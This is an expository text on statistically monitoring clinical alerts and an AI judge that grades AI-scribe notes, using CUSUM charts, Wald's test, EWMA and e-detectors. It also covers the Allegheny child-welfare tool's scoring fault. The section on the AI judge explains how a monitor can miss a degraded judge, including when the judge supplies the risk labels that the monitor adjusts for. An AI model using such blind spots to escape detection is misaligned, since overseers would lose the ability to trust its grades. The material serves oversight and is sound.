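The nine unexplained anomalies were hard to investigate because some were up to five years old and the record system had overwritten earlier versions of the rules. One anomaly involved a rule that alerted doctors that a patient's insurer required a particular admitting team. It fired 60 to 80 times a month until it stopped in September 2012. In late 2015, staff introduced a nearly identical alert, and the analyst who built it did not know the first one existed.

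Four malfunctions in 8,300 alert-months works out to about one a year for a hospital with 200 rules. The true rate is probably higher, since some of the nine unexplained anomalies may also have been malfunctions.

### Control charts against expert eyes

Kassakian and colleagues also tested whether control charts would find the same anomalies. They used c-charts, which plot a count and assume that the number of opportunities for an alert stays roughly constant. A chart flagged a rule if it failed any of four tests:

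1. One point lies more than three standard deviations from the average.
2. Two of three consecutive points lie more than two standard deviations from the average, on the same side.
3. Eight or more consecutive points fall on the same side of the average.
4. Six or more values rise or fall steadily.

Of the 226 rules, 154 had a stable enough history to chart, including 19 of the 21 that the expert had judged anomalous. The charts flagged 18 of those 19 and missed a urinary-catheter alert with a single odd point inside the limits. They also flagged 44 rules that the expert had considered normal, so only 29% of the 62 flagged rules matched the expert's judgment.

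That 29% measures agreement with the expert. Only three of the 62 flagged rules, about 5%, were confirmed malfunctions. (The flu reminder could not be charted because it stops every summer.) The team never investigated the 44 extra flags, so they may include faults that the expert missed. To check the expert's work, a second reviewer classified only ten of the plots and agreed on all of them.

Many of the 44 flags could be due to chance. Kassakian's thesis shows that 11 of the 18 anomalies the charts caught had failed only the test for eight points in a row. A stable process produces such a run about once in 255 periods, as in the earlier coin-toss example. The average rule had about 37 months of data, or 160 weeks, so a stable rule charted weekly would have more than a 40% chance of at least one such run. Overdispersion would add more false alarms, as it does on a p-chart.

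### A standing programme in Boston

The cause of a change is easier to find while the change is recent. *The Value of Monitoring Clinical Decision Support Interventions* (Yoshida, Fei and colleagues, 2018) describes a programme at Partners HealthCare, a Boston health system that includes two large academic medical centres. Before activation, every new or revised alert there ran silently for at least two weeks, which meant the software recorded each time the alert would have fired but showed clinicians nothing. Engineers compared the number of recorded firings with the number of patients they expected to qualify, and checked a random sample of firings against patients' records.

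The sample size is 60 because 60 randomly chosen firings, if all are correct, give roughly 95% confidence that the true error rate is below 5%. If 5% of firings were wrong, the chance that all 60 would be correct is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%.

In about two years, 248 alerts and reminders went through this process. The team found a malfunction or a significant opportunity for improvement in 92 of them (37%) during the silent period, although all had passed formal testing. Another 45 (18%) had problems just after activation, nearly always because of errors in moving them from the test system to the live one. One reminder, which asked doctors to record a patient's main problem, would have fired for more than 1,000 patients a day. Chart reviews showed it was firing in emergency departments and around surgery, where the team didn't want it. After several corrections, it fired for fewer than 100 patients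 a day.

Silent running also helps interpret the override rate later, because it shows how often clinicians take the recommended action without a prompt. If 30% of patients would have got the recommended test anyway, and 40% get it once the alert is live, the alert accounts for only ten of those 40 percentage points.

After activation, an algorithm checked every active alert each week, about 570 by June 2017. It fitted a forecasting model that estimates how heavily to weight recent days against older ones. A heavy weight on recent days suggests that the older data are no longer a good guide, so the algorithm flagged any alert whose weight exceeded a threshold. To test the algorithm, two team members judged 380 plots by eye. The published accuracy figures imply that eight plots showed a real change, and that the algorithm detected six of those and wrongly flagged 14 others.

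Between November 2016 and September 2017, the algorithm flagged 128 possible changes in alert patterns. Engineers reviewed 97 of them and judged 68 (70%) to be real. Only five of the real changes (5% of the 97) led to a revision of the alert, and the other 63 needed no action. Of the remaining 29 reviewed, 24 were false positives and five were still under investigation.

Yoshida and colleagues count a real but harmless change as a true positive, whereas Kassakian and colleagues count an expected change as a false positive. The two sets of results are easier to compare by what the investigation found:

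| Result of the investigation | Oregon: anomalies chosen by eye | Boston: changes flagged by algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Investigated | 21 | 97 |
| Fault, or alert needed revision | 4 (19%) | 5 (5%) |
| Expected change, or real change needing no action | 8 (38%) | 63 (65%) |
| No real change | not a separate category | 24 (25%) |
| Unresolved | 9 (43%) | 5 (5%) |

A team that runs this kind of monitoring should therefore expect most of its investigations to end without a repair, though some of the repairs matter. In one case, guidance on ordering scans suddenly stopped appearing because an outside company's web service was down. Clinicians saw no error message, and Yoshida and colleagues note that some might have been glad not to see the guidance. The same alert also dropped on the Fourth of July because doctors ordered fewer scans, and the count alone looked much like a partial failure.

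The number of alerts can also stay steady when a rule's behavior changes. The Boston team made two corrections to a reminder about preventing blood clots. One slightly increased the number of alerts and the other slightly decreased it, so the total hardly changed, even though the reminder now reached a different and better-chosen set of patients. Two faults could offset each other in the same way.

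### Separating weekly rhythm from real change

Many alerts fire less at weekends, so a chart of daily counts needs some way to ignore the weekly rhythm. Liu, Wright and Hauskrecht (2017), in *Change-Point Detection Method for Clinical Decision Support System Rule Monitoring*, developed a method that does this and updates its verdict every day:

1. Replace each daily count x with √(x + 0.5). Large counts vary more than small ones, and the square root makes the variation roughly equal.
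2. Use the last 140 days to split the series into a weekly pattern, a slow trend and a remainder, then subtract only the weekly pattern. The trend has to stay in, because a real change would partly show up there.
3. Take the last 14 days and consider each day on which the mean could have changed. Compare how probable the data are if the mean changed that day with how probable they are if it never changed. The logarithm of this likelihood ratio is the day's score.
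4. Take the highest score, and signal if it exceeds a threshold.

The method models noise with a Student's t-distribution, which allows for occasional extreme values, so a single unusual day has less influence than it would under a normal distribution. It requires at least seven days of data before the suspected change but only one day after it, so it can test for a change without much new data.

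A simplified version with normal noise of known standard deviation σ shows why large changes are quick to find. If there are a days before the change and b days after it, and the means differ by d, the score is

ab/(a + b) × d²/(2σ²)

Suppose an alert fires about 100 times a day and the count drops to 50. On the square-root scale, d is about 2.9 and σ is about 0.5. The score is about 16 after one day and 40 after three. If the count drops only to 90, the score is about 1.8 even after a full week, and chance alone often produces a score that high.

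Liu and colleagues tested the method on about five years of data from a large teaching hospital. They used 14 rules with 22 known changes, which were either deliberate edits or confirmed problems. They also simulated changes of different sizes in four rules with no known changes by multiplying part of each series by a fixed factor. For every method, they plotted the average detection delay against the false-positive rate, which is the share of normal days that the method wrongly flags. They counted a change still undetected after 13 days as a delay of 14 days.

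On the real data, the new method had a shorter delay than the others at almost every false-positive rate. The table gives the delay in days, averaged over false-positive rates from 0% to 100%. The table also includes a later method from *Change-Point Detection for Monitoring Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Liu, Wright and colleagues), which waits one extra day to distinguish a one-day spike from a lasting shift.

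| Method | Real changes | Simulated doubling | Simulated 20% rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random scores | 1.88 | 2.37 | 2.01 |
| Comparison of ranks | 1.16 | 1.21 | 1.74 |
| Change in a normal distribution | 0.98 | 1.26 | 2.24 |
| Likelihood ratio for Poisson counts | 0.62 | 1.19 | 2.26 |
| Weekly adjustment and likelihood ratio | 0.32 | 0.39 | 1.72 |
| Later method | 0.19 | 0.28 | 1.88 |

For a 20% rise, none of the methods did much better than random scores. The averages also understate the delays to expect in practice, because they include false-positive rates that no hospital would tolerate. More usefully, the later paper reports that its own method had a mean delay of 3.3 days at a false-positive rate of 1%, and 1.2 days at 5%.

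Even a 1% daily false-alarm rate per rule is high when a hospital monitors many rules. With 570 active alerts, as in Boston, it would produce about six false alarms a day, and a 5% rate would produce about 28. Limiting false alarms to one a week would require a rate of about 0.025%, and neither paper reports the detection delay at that rate.

The 2017 method adjusts only for the day of the week. A public holiday or a sudden influx of patients can still trigger it, and a slow decline can go undetected because each 14-day window contains so little of the change. A hospital could make the same day-of-the-week adjustment to an override rate if, for example, weekend staff respond to alerts differently. It would first need enough alerts each day for the daily rate to be reliable.

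### Screening by overrides at the Mayo Clinic

*A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* starts from overrides instead of alert firings. A team at the Mayo Clinic examined about 1,500 different pop-up alerts in its hospitals from January to June 2023, leaving out drug-interaction and drug-allergy alerts. The team counted an alert as overridden whenever the user took no action on it.

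Eleven alerts produced nearly half of all overrides. The team labelled eight of them stable and three "emerging", because the number of overrides for those three had risen sharply. The average override rate was 95.0% for the stable alerts, 95.3% for the emerging ones and 74.9% for the rest. The rate therefore distinguished the eleven from other alerts, but the team needed the number of overrides to tell which of them had changed.

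The study uses "malfunction" broadly, to include alerts that work as built but don't suit the people who see them. A panel of more than thirty experts reviewed the eight stable alerts and attributed three to poor design, four to regulatory requirements and one to overlapping workflows. For example, an alert about suicide risk fired for patients with an old diagnosis of depression, regardless of why they were admitted. The panel also said that patient volume and acuity affect overrides of the emergency-department alert, but the paper gives no data to support this.

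The team investigated one emerging alert in detail. It warned staff when a patient's isolation precautions didn't match their infection, and its overrides rose sharply in April 2023, mostly at one site. Technical staff found no error in the rule and no change to the software. Interviews suggested several other possible causes. The hospital had stopped requiring everyone to wear masks around that time, and the alert was interrupting bedside nurses, who thought enforcing isolation was the infection-control team's job. Many of the nurses were new, and the site had more complex patients than the others. The study did not estimate how much each of these may have contributed. The team recommended showing the alert only to infection-control staff, as a silent list.

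### What clinicians write when they override

Many alert systems let clinicians type a reason when they override an alert. These comments can reveal a fault directly, for instance if a doctor writes that the patient already takes the recommended drug. Informatics teams at two sites monitored such comments daily and received 623,270 of them in 30 months, along with 2,639 comments submitted with ratings of the alerts. In four case studies from these sites, the feedback exposed errors in how alerts were built, inaccurate medical content, confusing screens, and unusual workflows that an alert didn't fit.

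Override data have helped find faults elsewhere. *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* classifies 68 cases from 14 US sites, which its authors collected through interviews, surveys, and analysis of alert firing rates and overrides.

Unlike counts, comments can point to the cause of a problem as well as its existence. They can also expose a rule that has been wrong since its first day, which would look normal on a chart. But two sites that together receive about 680 override comments a day need an efficient way to find the useful ones, and the case studies do not establish what share of comments reveals a fault. Clinicians also can't leave an override comment unless the alert appears, and three of the four malfunctions in Oregon stopped an alert from appearing.

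## Clinicians checking an AI judge: cumulative-sum charts

Language models now write clinical notes, and developers use other language models to grade them. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) calls the grading model an AI judge. Its main example is an AI scribe, software that drafts the record of a patient's visit. The judge grades each draft against a rubric that clinicians designed. One vendor's system drafts notes for more than a million visits a week, far more than clinicians could read. The judge's grades may therefore determine which notes a clinician sees or which version of the scribe goes live.

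The judge can get worse after release, so Abou Mrad and colleagues want clinicians to keep grading a random sample of cases, and they propose tracking how often the clinicians disagree with the judge. They name two methods for this, the cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart and the sequential probability-ratio test. Their article is a proposal and presents no data.

The quantity to track is the disagreement rate, the share of audited notes on which the clinician and the judge reach different verdicts. It resembles an override rate, except that the clinician grades each note without seeing the judge's verdict and so has nothing to reject. Abou Mrad and colleagues insist on this blinding, citing the mammography experiment mentioned earlier, in which incorrect suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of even experienced radiologists. If auditors could see the verdict and tended to go along with it, the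 disagreement rate would stay low while the judge got worse.

A rise in disagreement could mean that the judge has changed, for instance because its developer updated the underlying model, or that the scribe or the case mix has changed. In one of the article's scenarios, clinicians find more notes without follow-up instructions while the judge's scores hold steady, so the scribe has got worse and the judge has missed it. A new clinician auditor could also change the rate, even if the software stayed the same. The article doesn't list this explanation, but it cites an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three specialists reached only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's flags were meaningful.

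The disagreement rate also combines two kinds of error, passing unsafe notes and failing safe ones. Abou Mrad and colleagues construct an example in which the judge disagrees with clinicians on 10 of 100 notes, with five errors of each kind. The judge caught 90% of the unsafe notes if there were 50 of them, but none if there were only five. A hospital could chart the two kinds of error separately, but each chart would then have fewer events.

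### Scoring each case

Suppose auditors normally disagree with the judge on 8% of notes, and the hospital wants to know if this rises to 12%. Call these rates p0 and p1. A disagreement is 12/8, or 1.5, times as probable at the higher rate as at the lower one. An agreement is 88/92, or 0.957, times as probable. For independent cases these ratios multiply, so their logarithms add. The score W for each case is the logarithm of its ratio:

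- W = ln(p1/p0) = +0.405 for a disagreement
- W = ln((1 − p1)/(1 − p0)) = −0.044 for an agreement

The chart keeps a running total S, which starts at zero and never goes below it:

S = max(0, previous S + W)

It signals when S reaches a threshold h. For an override log, an override takes the place of a disagreement and nothing else changes. Here are ten audited notes with three disagreements:

| Note | Auditor and judge | Score | S |
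| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | agree | −0.044 | 0 |
| 2 | disagree | +0.405 | 0.405 |
| 3 | agree | −0.044 | 0.361 |
| 4 | agree | −0.044 | 0.317 |
| 5 | agree | −0.044 | 0.272 |
| 6 | disagree | +0.405 | 0.678 |
| 7 | agree | −0.044 | 0.633 |
| 8 | disagree | +0.405 | 1.039 |
| 9 | agree | −0.044 | 0.994 |
| 10 | agree | −0.044 | 0.950 |

It takes about nine agreements to cancel one disagreement. The total, S, therefore tends to rise when auditors disagree on more than 9.9% of notes and to fall when they disagree on fewer. If the chart signals, the last time S was at zero is a rough estimate of when the change began, which helps in finding the cause.

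This chart detects only rises in the disagreement rate. A hospital that also wants to detect falls, which might mean that auditors have stopped reading carefully, can run a second chart. To detect a fall from 8% to 5%, each agreement would score +0.032 and each disagreement −0.470.

The sequential probability-ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, adds up the same scores without the floor at zero. It stops when the total reaches either an upper boundary, which favours p1, or a lower one, which favours p0. For a 1% chance of wrongly declaring a rise and a 10% chance of missing one, Wald's formulas put the boundaries at about 4.5 and −2.3. If the judge hasn't changed, the test usually ends at the lower boundary, after roughly 260 audits on average. The test suits a one-off question, such as whether a new version of the judge is as good as the old one.

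Open-ended monitoring needs the floor. Without it, the sum would average −4.2 after 500 ordinary audits, and after a rise to 12% it would need about 440 more audits to return to zero. A CUSUM is in effect a series of Wald's tests with the lower boundary at zero, each starting as soon as the last one ends.

Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, show how much the floor matters when monitoring surgeons' death rates. They compared a CUSUM with a popular chart that adds up expected minus observed deaths and has no floor. In simulations with a 10% death rate, they set patients 94 to 99 to die. At patient 100, the CUSUM was over its limit in every run, but the other chart was over its limit in only 32% of runs because earlier survivals had offset the deaths.

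### Choosing the threshold

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection. The last two columns of this table come from a standard approximation for random walks, and the delays assume that S is zero when the rate rises.

| Threshold h | Guaranteed minimum average run length, eʰ | Average cases to a false alarm at 8% | Average cases to a signal after a rise to 12% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
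| 3 | 20 | 2,300 | 230 |
| 4 | 55 | 7,000 | 330 |
| 5 | 148 | 20,000 | 440 |
| 6 | 403 | 55,000 | 540 |
| 9.9 | 20,000 | 2.8 million | 950 |

Each extra unit of h makes false alarms almost three times as rare but adds only about 105 cases to the delay. A hospital that audits 100 notes a week and sets h at 5 would have a false alarm about once in four years and detect the rise in a little over four weeks. A weekly p-chart with the usual three-standard-error limits would take about 11 weeks to detect the same rise. A CUSUM with the same false-alarm rate as that p-chart would take about five weeks, because it keeps the evidence from earlier weeks.

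*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) proves the mathematical guarantee in the second column for a much wider class of methods. The proof uses the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic, which multiplies the likelihood ratios from each possible starting point of a change to the present, then adds up these products. The CUSUM is the logarithm of the largest product, or zero if that is higher. While nothing has changed, each product averages 1, so the sum after n cases averages n. Likewise, the average sum at the moment of an alarm equals the average number of cases so far. If the alarm sounds only once the sum has reached eʰ, the average run length must therefore be at least eʰ. The largest product can't exceed the sum, so the CUSUM takes at least as long to reach its threshold, h.

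To guarantee 20,000 cases between false alarms in this way, h has to be ln(20,000), or about 9.9. At a 12% disagreement rate each case adds 0.0095 to the total on average, so climbing to 9.9 takes roughly 1,040 cases. (The floor at zero gives the total a small lift early on, and the approximation in the table allows for this, which is why it gives 950.)

The guarantee is very conservative for a CUSUM. With a limit of 2.9 and a 5% death rate, Steiner and Woodall get an average run length of about 1,300 patients, compared with the guaranteed 18. A hospital that trusts its baseline can therefore calculate the run length directly. *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts* (Steiner, Cook and colleagues, 2000) does this by dividing the range from zero to h into about 250 small steps and calculating the probability of moving from each step to every other.

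The direct calculation depends heavily on the baseline. If the true stable rate is 9% but the hospital has estimated 8%, the average wait for a false alarm at h = 5 drops from 20,000 cases to about 3,900. An estimate from 1,000 audits has a standard error of 0.86 percentage points, so one-point errors are common. Overdispersion also shortens the wait. If the true rate varies from week to week with a standard deviation of one percentage point, as in the earlier hospital example, and the hospital audits 100 notes a week, the wait falls to roughly 12,000 cases.

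### What the optimality results promise

In 1971 Gary Lorden proposed judging a detection method by its worst average delay, considering every possible time of the change and everything that could have happened just before it. For a CUSUM, the worst case is a change that arrives when S is at zero. Lorden showed that the CUSUM's worst average delay comes close to the shortest possible as false alarms become very rare. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that it is exactly the shortest possible at any given average run length.

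For the hospital, this means that with one false alarm every 20,000 cases, no other way of analysing the same audits has a worst-case average delay shorter than about 440 cases. To detect a change sooner, the hospital must audit more notes per week or accept more false alarms.

The result assumes that the cases are independent, that p0 and p1 are known, and that the rate jumps from one to the other and stays there. The choice of p1 matters in practice. If disagreement rises only to 10%, the chart designed for 12% takes about 1,300 cases on average to signal, because at 10% the total barely drifts upwards. Steiner and Woodall simulated a similar example, in which a death rate rose from 10% to 12.5% after 100 patients. A chart tuned to a doubling of the odds was over its limit at patient 200 in 12% of runs, compared with 15% for a chart tuned to the actual change. Neither figure is high, because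 100 patients provide little evidence of a rise of 2.5 points.

### Adjusting for case mix

Suppose auditors disagree with the judge on 4% of notes about a single complaint and 20% of notes about several complaints. If a quarter of the notes cover several complaints, the overall rate is 8%. If a new clinic for elderly patients raises the share of these notes to half, the overall rate becomes 12%. A plain CUSUM signals after about 440 cases, just as it would if a fault in the judge had caused the increase.

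Steiner and colleagues solved the equivalent problem for surgeons, whose patients differ greatly in their risk of dying. Each case gets its own expected probability pᵢ, and the chart tests whether the odds have risen by the same factor R for every case. If the odds of disagreement were pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ), they become R times that, which corresponds to a probability of R·pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ + R·pᵢ). Dividing the new probability by the old one gives a ratio of R/(1 − pᵢ + R·pᵢ) for a disagreement. For an agreement, the ratio is 1/(1 − pᵢ + R·pᵢ). With y equal to 1 for a disagreement and 0 for an agreement, the logarithm in both cases is

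W = y·ln R − ln(1 − pᵢ + R·pᵢ)

With pᵢ fixed at 8% and R at 1.57, the scores are again +0.405 and −0.044, so the plain chart is a special case. With the two kinds of note scored separately, they are:

| Kind of note | Expected disagreement | Score if auditor disagrees | Score if auditor agrees | Average score when nothing has changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single complaint | 4% | +0.427 | −0.022 | −0.004 |
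| Several complaints | 20% | +0.342 | −0.108 | −0.018 |

A disagreement on a harder note raises the total less, and an agreement on one lowers it more. The average change is negative for both harder and easier notes, so the total tends to fall whatever the mix, and the new clinic doesn't produce a signal.

Steiner and colleagues tested the adjustment on 6,994 heart operations at one British centre between 1992 and 1998. They fitted a risk model to the first two years, which estimated individual patients' risk of death at between 2.5% and 86%. From 1994 on, one unadjusted chart signalled that the trainee surgeons were doing unusually well, and another signalled that an experienced surgeon was doing badly. Both signals disappeared after adjustment. The trainees had been getting easier patients, and when an operation ran into serious difficulty, a senior surgeon took over and the case went on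 the senior surgeon's record.

If the risk model omits something that makes cases harder, a change in case mix still looks like a change in performance after adjustment. Evidence to the UK's Thirlwall Inquiry includes CUSUM charts of deaths among older patients of 1,009 family doctors between 1993 and 1999. Twelve doctors crossed the alarm threshold, including Harold Shipman, who murdered many of his patients. Eleven of the twelve worked in areas with more care homes than average.

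The opposite error is to adjust for something that the fault itself changes. Steiner and colleagues warn that a surgeon who can influence the recorded risk, even unwittingly, may always seem to do better than predicted. The same could happen if the judge supplied the label "several complaints". Suppose an update makes the judge attach that label to half of all notes instead of a quarter, and also raises the true disagreement rate from 8% to 12%. The risk model would then predict 12% because more notes carry the label, so the chart would not signal. Risk factors should therefore come from the patient's record or the appointment system, which the judge can't alter.

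### Retrospective tests and charts in use

The medical evidence for these methods concerns deaths and prescriptions, not disagreements with software. Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003), in *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, ran Wald's test on old records from two British scandals. One set covered heart operations on babies under one year old at Bristol Royal Infirmary from 1984 to 1995. The test could have raised an alarm there after the publication of a national register of heart operations in 1991. The other set covered Shipman's patients aged 65 and over from 1979 to 1997. The alarm could have come in 1985 or not until 1997, depending on the data source and on whom the researchers compared him with.

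The kind of test was the same, so that 12-year gap comes from the choice of baseline and data. The results are also retrospective, and the team knew that something had gone wrong in both places when it chose its boundaries, which it calls reasonable. A third set of records, from adult heart surgeons in London, produced no alarm.

England later put a CUSUM system for monitoring hospital deaths into practice. Imperial College London sent hospitals monthly alerts about individual diagnoses and procedures, adjusted for case mix by Steiner's method. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* estimates that chance alone could account for about one alert in five. The risk of death fell after alerts, but most of the fall came during the period the researchers had allowed for hospitals to receive the alert and act on it. Some of the fall was probably regression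 to the mean, since a chart tends to signal after a run of bad luck, and the next few months are usually better whatever anyone does. If a hospital revised its AI judge's rubric after an alarm and disagreement then fell, it would have the same difficulty telling whether the revision was the cause.

Walker, Bacon and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting change in comparison to peers in NHS prescribing data*, describe a larger system in routine use. Their website, OpenPrescribing, follows 32 measures of prescribing at 7,578 general practices in England. A typical measure is the share of prescriptions for one contraceptive pill that name the expensive brand. Each month the software ranks every practice against the others as a percentile. A CUSUM then adds up how far the percentile x has moved from its average μ over a 12-month baseline:

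C = max(0, previous C + x − μ − K)

The allowance K is half a standard deviation, so small movements don't accumulate. The software sends an alert when C reaches five standard deviations. A second sum tracks falls. After an alert, the software moves the baseline to the most recent 12 months and sends further alerts if the change continues.

In November 2016 the average practice received 2.7 alerts, about 20,000 across all practices. For the average measure, 3.9% of practices got an alert for a rise and 4.3% for a fall. If each month's percentile were an independent draw from a normal distribution with a known mean, a chart with these settings would signal about once in 465 months, or 0.2% of the time. Alerts were nearly forty times as frequent as that. Some of the excess must be real change, and some comes from the repeat alerts. Some also arises because successive months resemble each other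 and 12 months of data give a poor estimate of the mean and standard deviation. Walker and colleagues thought the number of alerts was appropriate but hadn't formally assessed how useful they were.

Ranking against peers removes influences that affect everyone, such as the winter rise in antibiotic prescriptions. This is a serious drawback when monitoring software, because it can also hide a shared fault. If many hospitals use the same AI judge and its developer releases a faulty update, disagreement could rise at all of them together, and no hospital's percentile would move. A percentile can also move mainly because the peers changed. One group of practices rose from the 3rd percentile for the branded pill in May 2012 to the 27th by August 2013, largely because the others had switched to the cheap version.

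### EWMA charts and e-detectors

A hospital may not want to commit itself to a single p1. An EWMA chart (exponentially weighted moving average) doesn't require one. It plots a running average in which older cases gradually lose weight. With x equal to 1 for a disagreement and 0 for an agreement,

z = λ·x + (1 − λ)·previous z

where λ is the weight of the newest case. The long-run standard error of z is √(λ·p0(1 − p0)/(2 − λ)). With λ = 0.002 and a baseline of 8% this is 0.86 percentage points, so limits at three standard errors are 5.4% and 10.6%. After a rise to 12%, the expected value of z passes the upper limit in about 515 cases.

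Auditors can read an EWMA as a recent disagreement rate, whereas a CUSUM of 3.7 means nothing to most people. The EWMA still needs a known baseline, and choosing λ, like choosing p1, sets the size of change the chart is best suited to detect, with a small λ for small changes and a large one for big changes. It also has no general guarantee about false alarms, so the hospital has to calculate or simulate the average run length, usually assuming that cases are independent. *Risk adjusted EWMA control chart based on support vector machine* cites a comparison by Neuburger and colleagues of four charts on yes-or-no clinical data, which found that different charts suited different sizes of change and that the CUSUM was good at detecting rises in adverse events quickly.

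E-detectors don't require cases to be independent, which is the assumption that most often fails. Shin and colleagues define an e-detector as a running measure of evidence that never goes below zero. As long as nothing has changed, its average value is no more than the average number of cases so far, whenever one chooses to stop. If the alarm sounds when the measure reaches A, the average run length is at least A. This guarantee is exact for any A, and the cases don't have to follow the same distribution either.

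The Shiryaev–Roberts statistic for the AI judge is an e-detector. After each case, it adds 1 to its previous value and multiplies the sum by 1.5 for a disagreement or 0.957 for an agreement. The average multiplier is at most 1 whenever the chance of disagreement, given everything that has happened so far, is at most 8%. This condition allows the rate to vary anywhere up to 8% and one case to influence the next. Shin and colleagues recommend the Shiryaev–Roberts version over the CUSUM when both use the same guaranteed threshold, because it always signals at least as early. With an alarm at 20,000, its average delay after a rise to 12% is roughly 500 cases, about half that of the CUSUM with h = 9.9. This is only about 60 cases longer than the 440-case delay of a CUSUM that relies on independence.

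However, the 8% is now a ceiling instead of an average. If normal weeks range from 7% to 9%, the ceiling has to be at least 9%, and small rises then take longer to detect. Shin and colleagues leave a similar gap in their example, which uses the points difference in each Cleveland Cavaliers basketball game. They treated an average difference of −1 or lower as the old state and anything above +1 as an improvement. The method signalled a change during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned to the team.

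E-detectors can also handle an unknown p1. The average of several e-detectors is also an e-detector, so the hospital can run one for 10%, one for 12% and one for 16% and apply the usual threshold to their average. In the worst case, the highest of the three has to reach three times the threshold. For a rise to 12%, that adds ln 3/0.0095, or about 115 cases, to the detection delay. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022), a review, notes that the number of detectors needed depends on the threshold and on the gap between the old and new states.

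### Testing a judge again and again

According to *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026), teams that monitor AI judges usually compare the judge with human labels over a rolling window and run an ordinary significance test at the 5% level each time a new observation arrives, rather than using any of the methods above. Each test is another chance for a false alarm, and in Li's experiments this procedure raised one on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed. On streams with a real change, 16 of its 60 detections came before the change.

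Li's alternative is an e-process, a running measure of evidence from which e-detectors are built. It limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, however long the monitoring lasts, which is a stricter guarantee than a long average run length. Shin and colleagues show that when their own method gives such a guarantee, it takes longer to detect changes that occur later. When Li swapped one version of a commercial model for another as the judge, the e-process detected the change in all 60 runs. The Page–Hinkley test, a classical method related to the CUSUM, stayed within its false-alarm limit but detected the same kind of change, a shift towards leniency, only 8% of the time.

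These experiments only partly apply to the hospital proposal. Li compared the judge with a fixed set of old human labels, so the human grading could not change. Clinicians who grade new notes every week can become stricter or more tired, and a sound statistical method will detect that just as it detects a change in the judge.

Li also simulated a drop in quality that affected only one topic. Separate monitors for each topic detected it, but a single monitor for all topics never did, even when the more expensive of two AI judges checked 30% of items. A hospital could keep a separate CUSUM for each kind of note. Ten charts at h = 5 produce about as many false alarms in total as one, since each receives only a tenth of the cases. But at 100 audits a week, each chart would take an average of 44 weeks to detect a rise to 12% in its kind of note, so the hospital would still want the pooled chart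 for changes that affect all notes.

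## The Allegheny child-welfare tool: a scoring fault and the workers who overrode it

Organisations seldom learn which outputs of a system in daily use were wrong, so they can rarely tell whether reviewers are catching errors or rejecting correct outputs. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, got this information by accident, after a technical fault in a tool that scores reports of child neglect.

### Who sees the score and what counts as an override

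Screeners at the county's child-welfare hotline take reports about children who may be at risk. State law requires an investigation if a report alleges abuse. For most other reports, which typically concern neglect, the screener recommends whether to investigate ("screen in") or not ("screen out"), and a supervisor decides.

Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given screeners and supervisors a risk score from 1 to 20, based on county records about the people in a report, such as earlier reports and jail bookings. The first version ran until November 2018 and used two statistical models. One estimated the chance that a child would be placed outside the home within two years if the county investigated. The other estimated the chance of a new report within two years if it didn't. Staff saw only the highest score across both models and all the children in the report. According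 to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), the investigators who later visit the family never see the score.

Most scores came without a recommendation, so a screener who saw a 9 and recommended an investigation hadn't overridden the tool. The exception was a "mandatory screen-in" label, which appeared when at least one child had a placement score of 18 or more. A supervisor could still screen out a labeled report by giving a written justification. Doing so is an override, and the exposure is the number of labeled reports. Associated Press reporters found that workers disagreed with the tool's scores about a third of the time, but for scores without a label, that figure depends on where one draws the line between high and low.

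Over the life of the first version, staff investigated 61% of the labelled reports, so the override rate was 39%. The department says this was partly because many of the children were older and the allegations didn't feel like abuse or neglect to staff. The tool gave these children high scores because of their long histories with child protection. Supervisors would therefore have overridden many labels even if the software had worked perfectly.

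### Two and a half years of wrong scores

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports that some database queries wrongly returned zero when the tool looked up a family's records during a call. A parent with three earlier reports, for example, could appear to have none. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services describes a programming error that could have this effect. Some queries searched the tables that hold finished records, but during a call the data were still in temporary tables. The original design called for about 1,000 variables, each with its own script, which made errors slow to trace and correct. Managers reviewed monthly quality reports on the tool, but the department concedes that its initial checks were insufficient.

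The fault lasted until February 2019, two and a half years after the launch, according to *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022). Screeners didn't know about it, but in a survey from the tool's first months, nearly three-quarters said they occasionally saw a score that seemed inaccurate, and another 11% said they often did. Any predictive tool will sometimes give a family a score that seems wrong, so these answers alone did not point to a software fault.

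Recalculating the inputs from the county's records gave the score that staff should have seen for each report. The reconstruction is imperfect because records change as a case develops. For example, staff may later identify a different person as the perpetrator, which changes the recalculated score even if the original query worked.

De-Arteaga and colleagues analysed 11,802 reports from August 2016 to December 2017. They left out reports that had no score, that the law required the county to investigate, or that were about families already under investigation. Cheng and Chouldechova had both scores for 14,475 reports from December 2016 to July 2018.

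None of these sources states what share of reports had a wrong score, but the fault probably affected many reports, most of them slightly. De-Arteaga and colleagues say that most displayed scores were equal or very close to the recalculated ones. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2023), two of whom had helped build the tool, write in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* that the fault affected only a small fraction of reports. But Cheng and Chouldechova found that the displayed score was most often too low, and by their averages it was about one point below the recalculated score. If the typical error was five points, at least a fifth of reports had a score that was too low. If it was two points, at least half did.

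### Overrides of wrong and correct labels

Staff investigated 66% of all reports that showed the "mandatory" label, but only 57% of those whose recalculated score did not justify it, so they overrode 43% of the wrong labels. This is an estimate of s. A label counts as wrong here if it didn't match the model's own corrected calculation, whether or not the child was safe.

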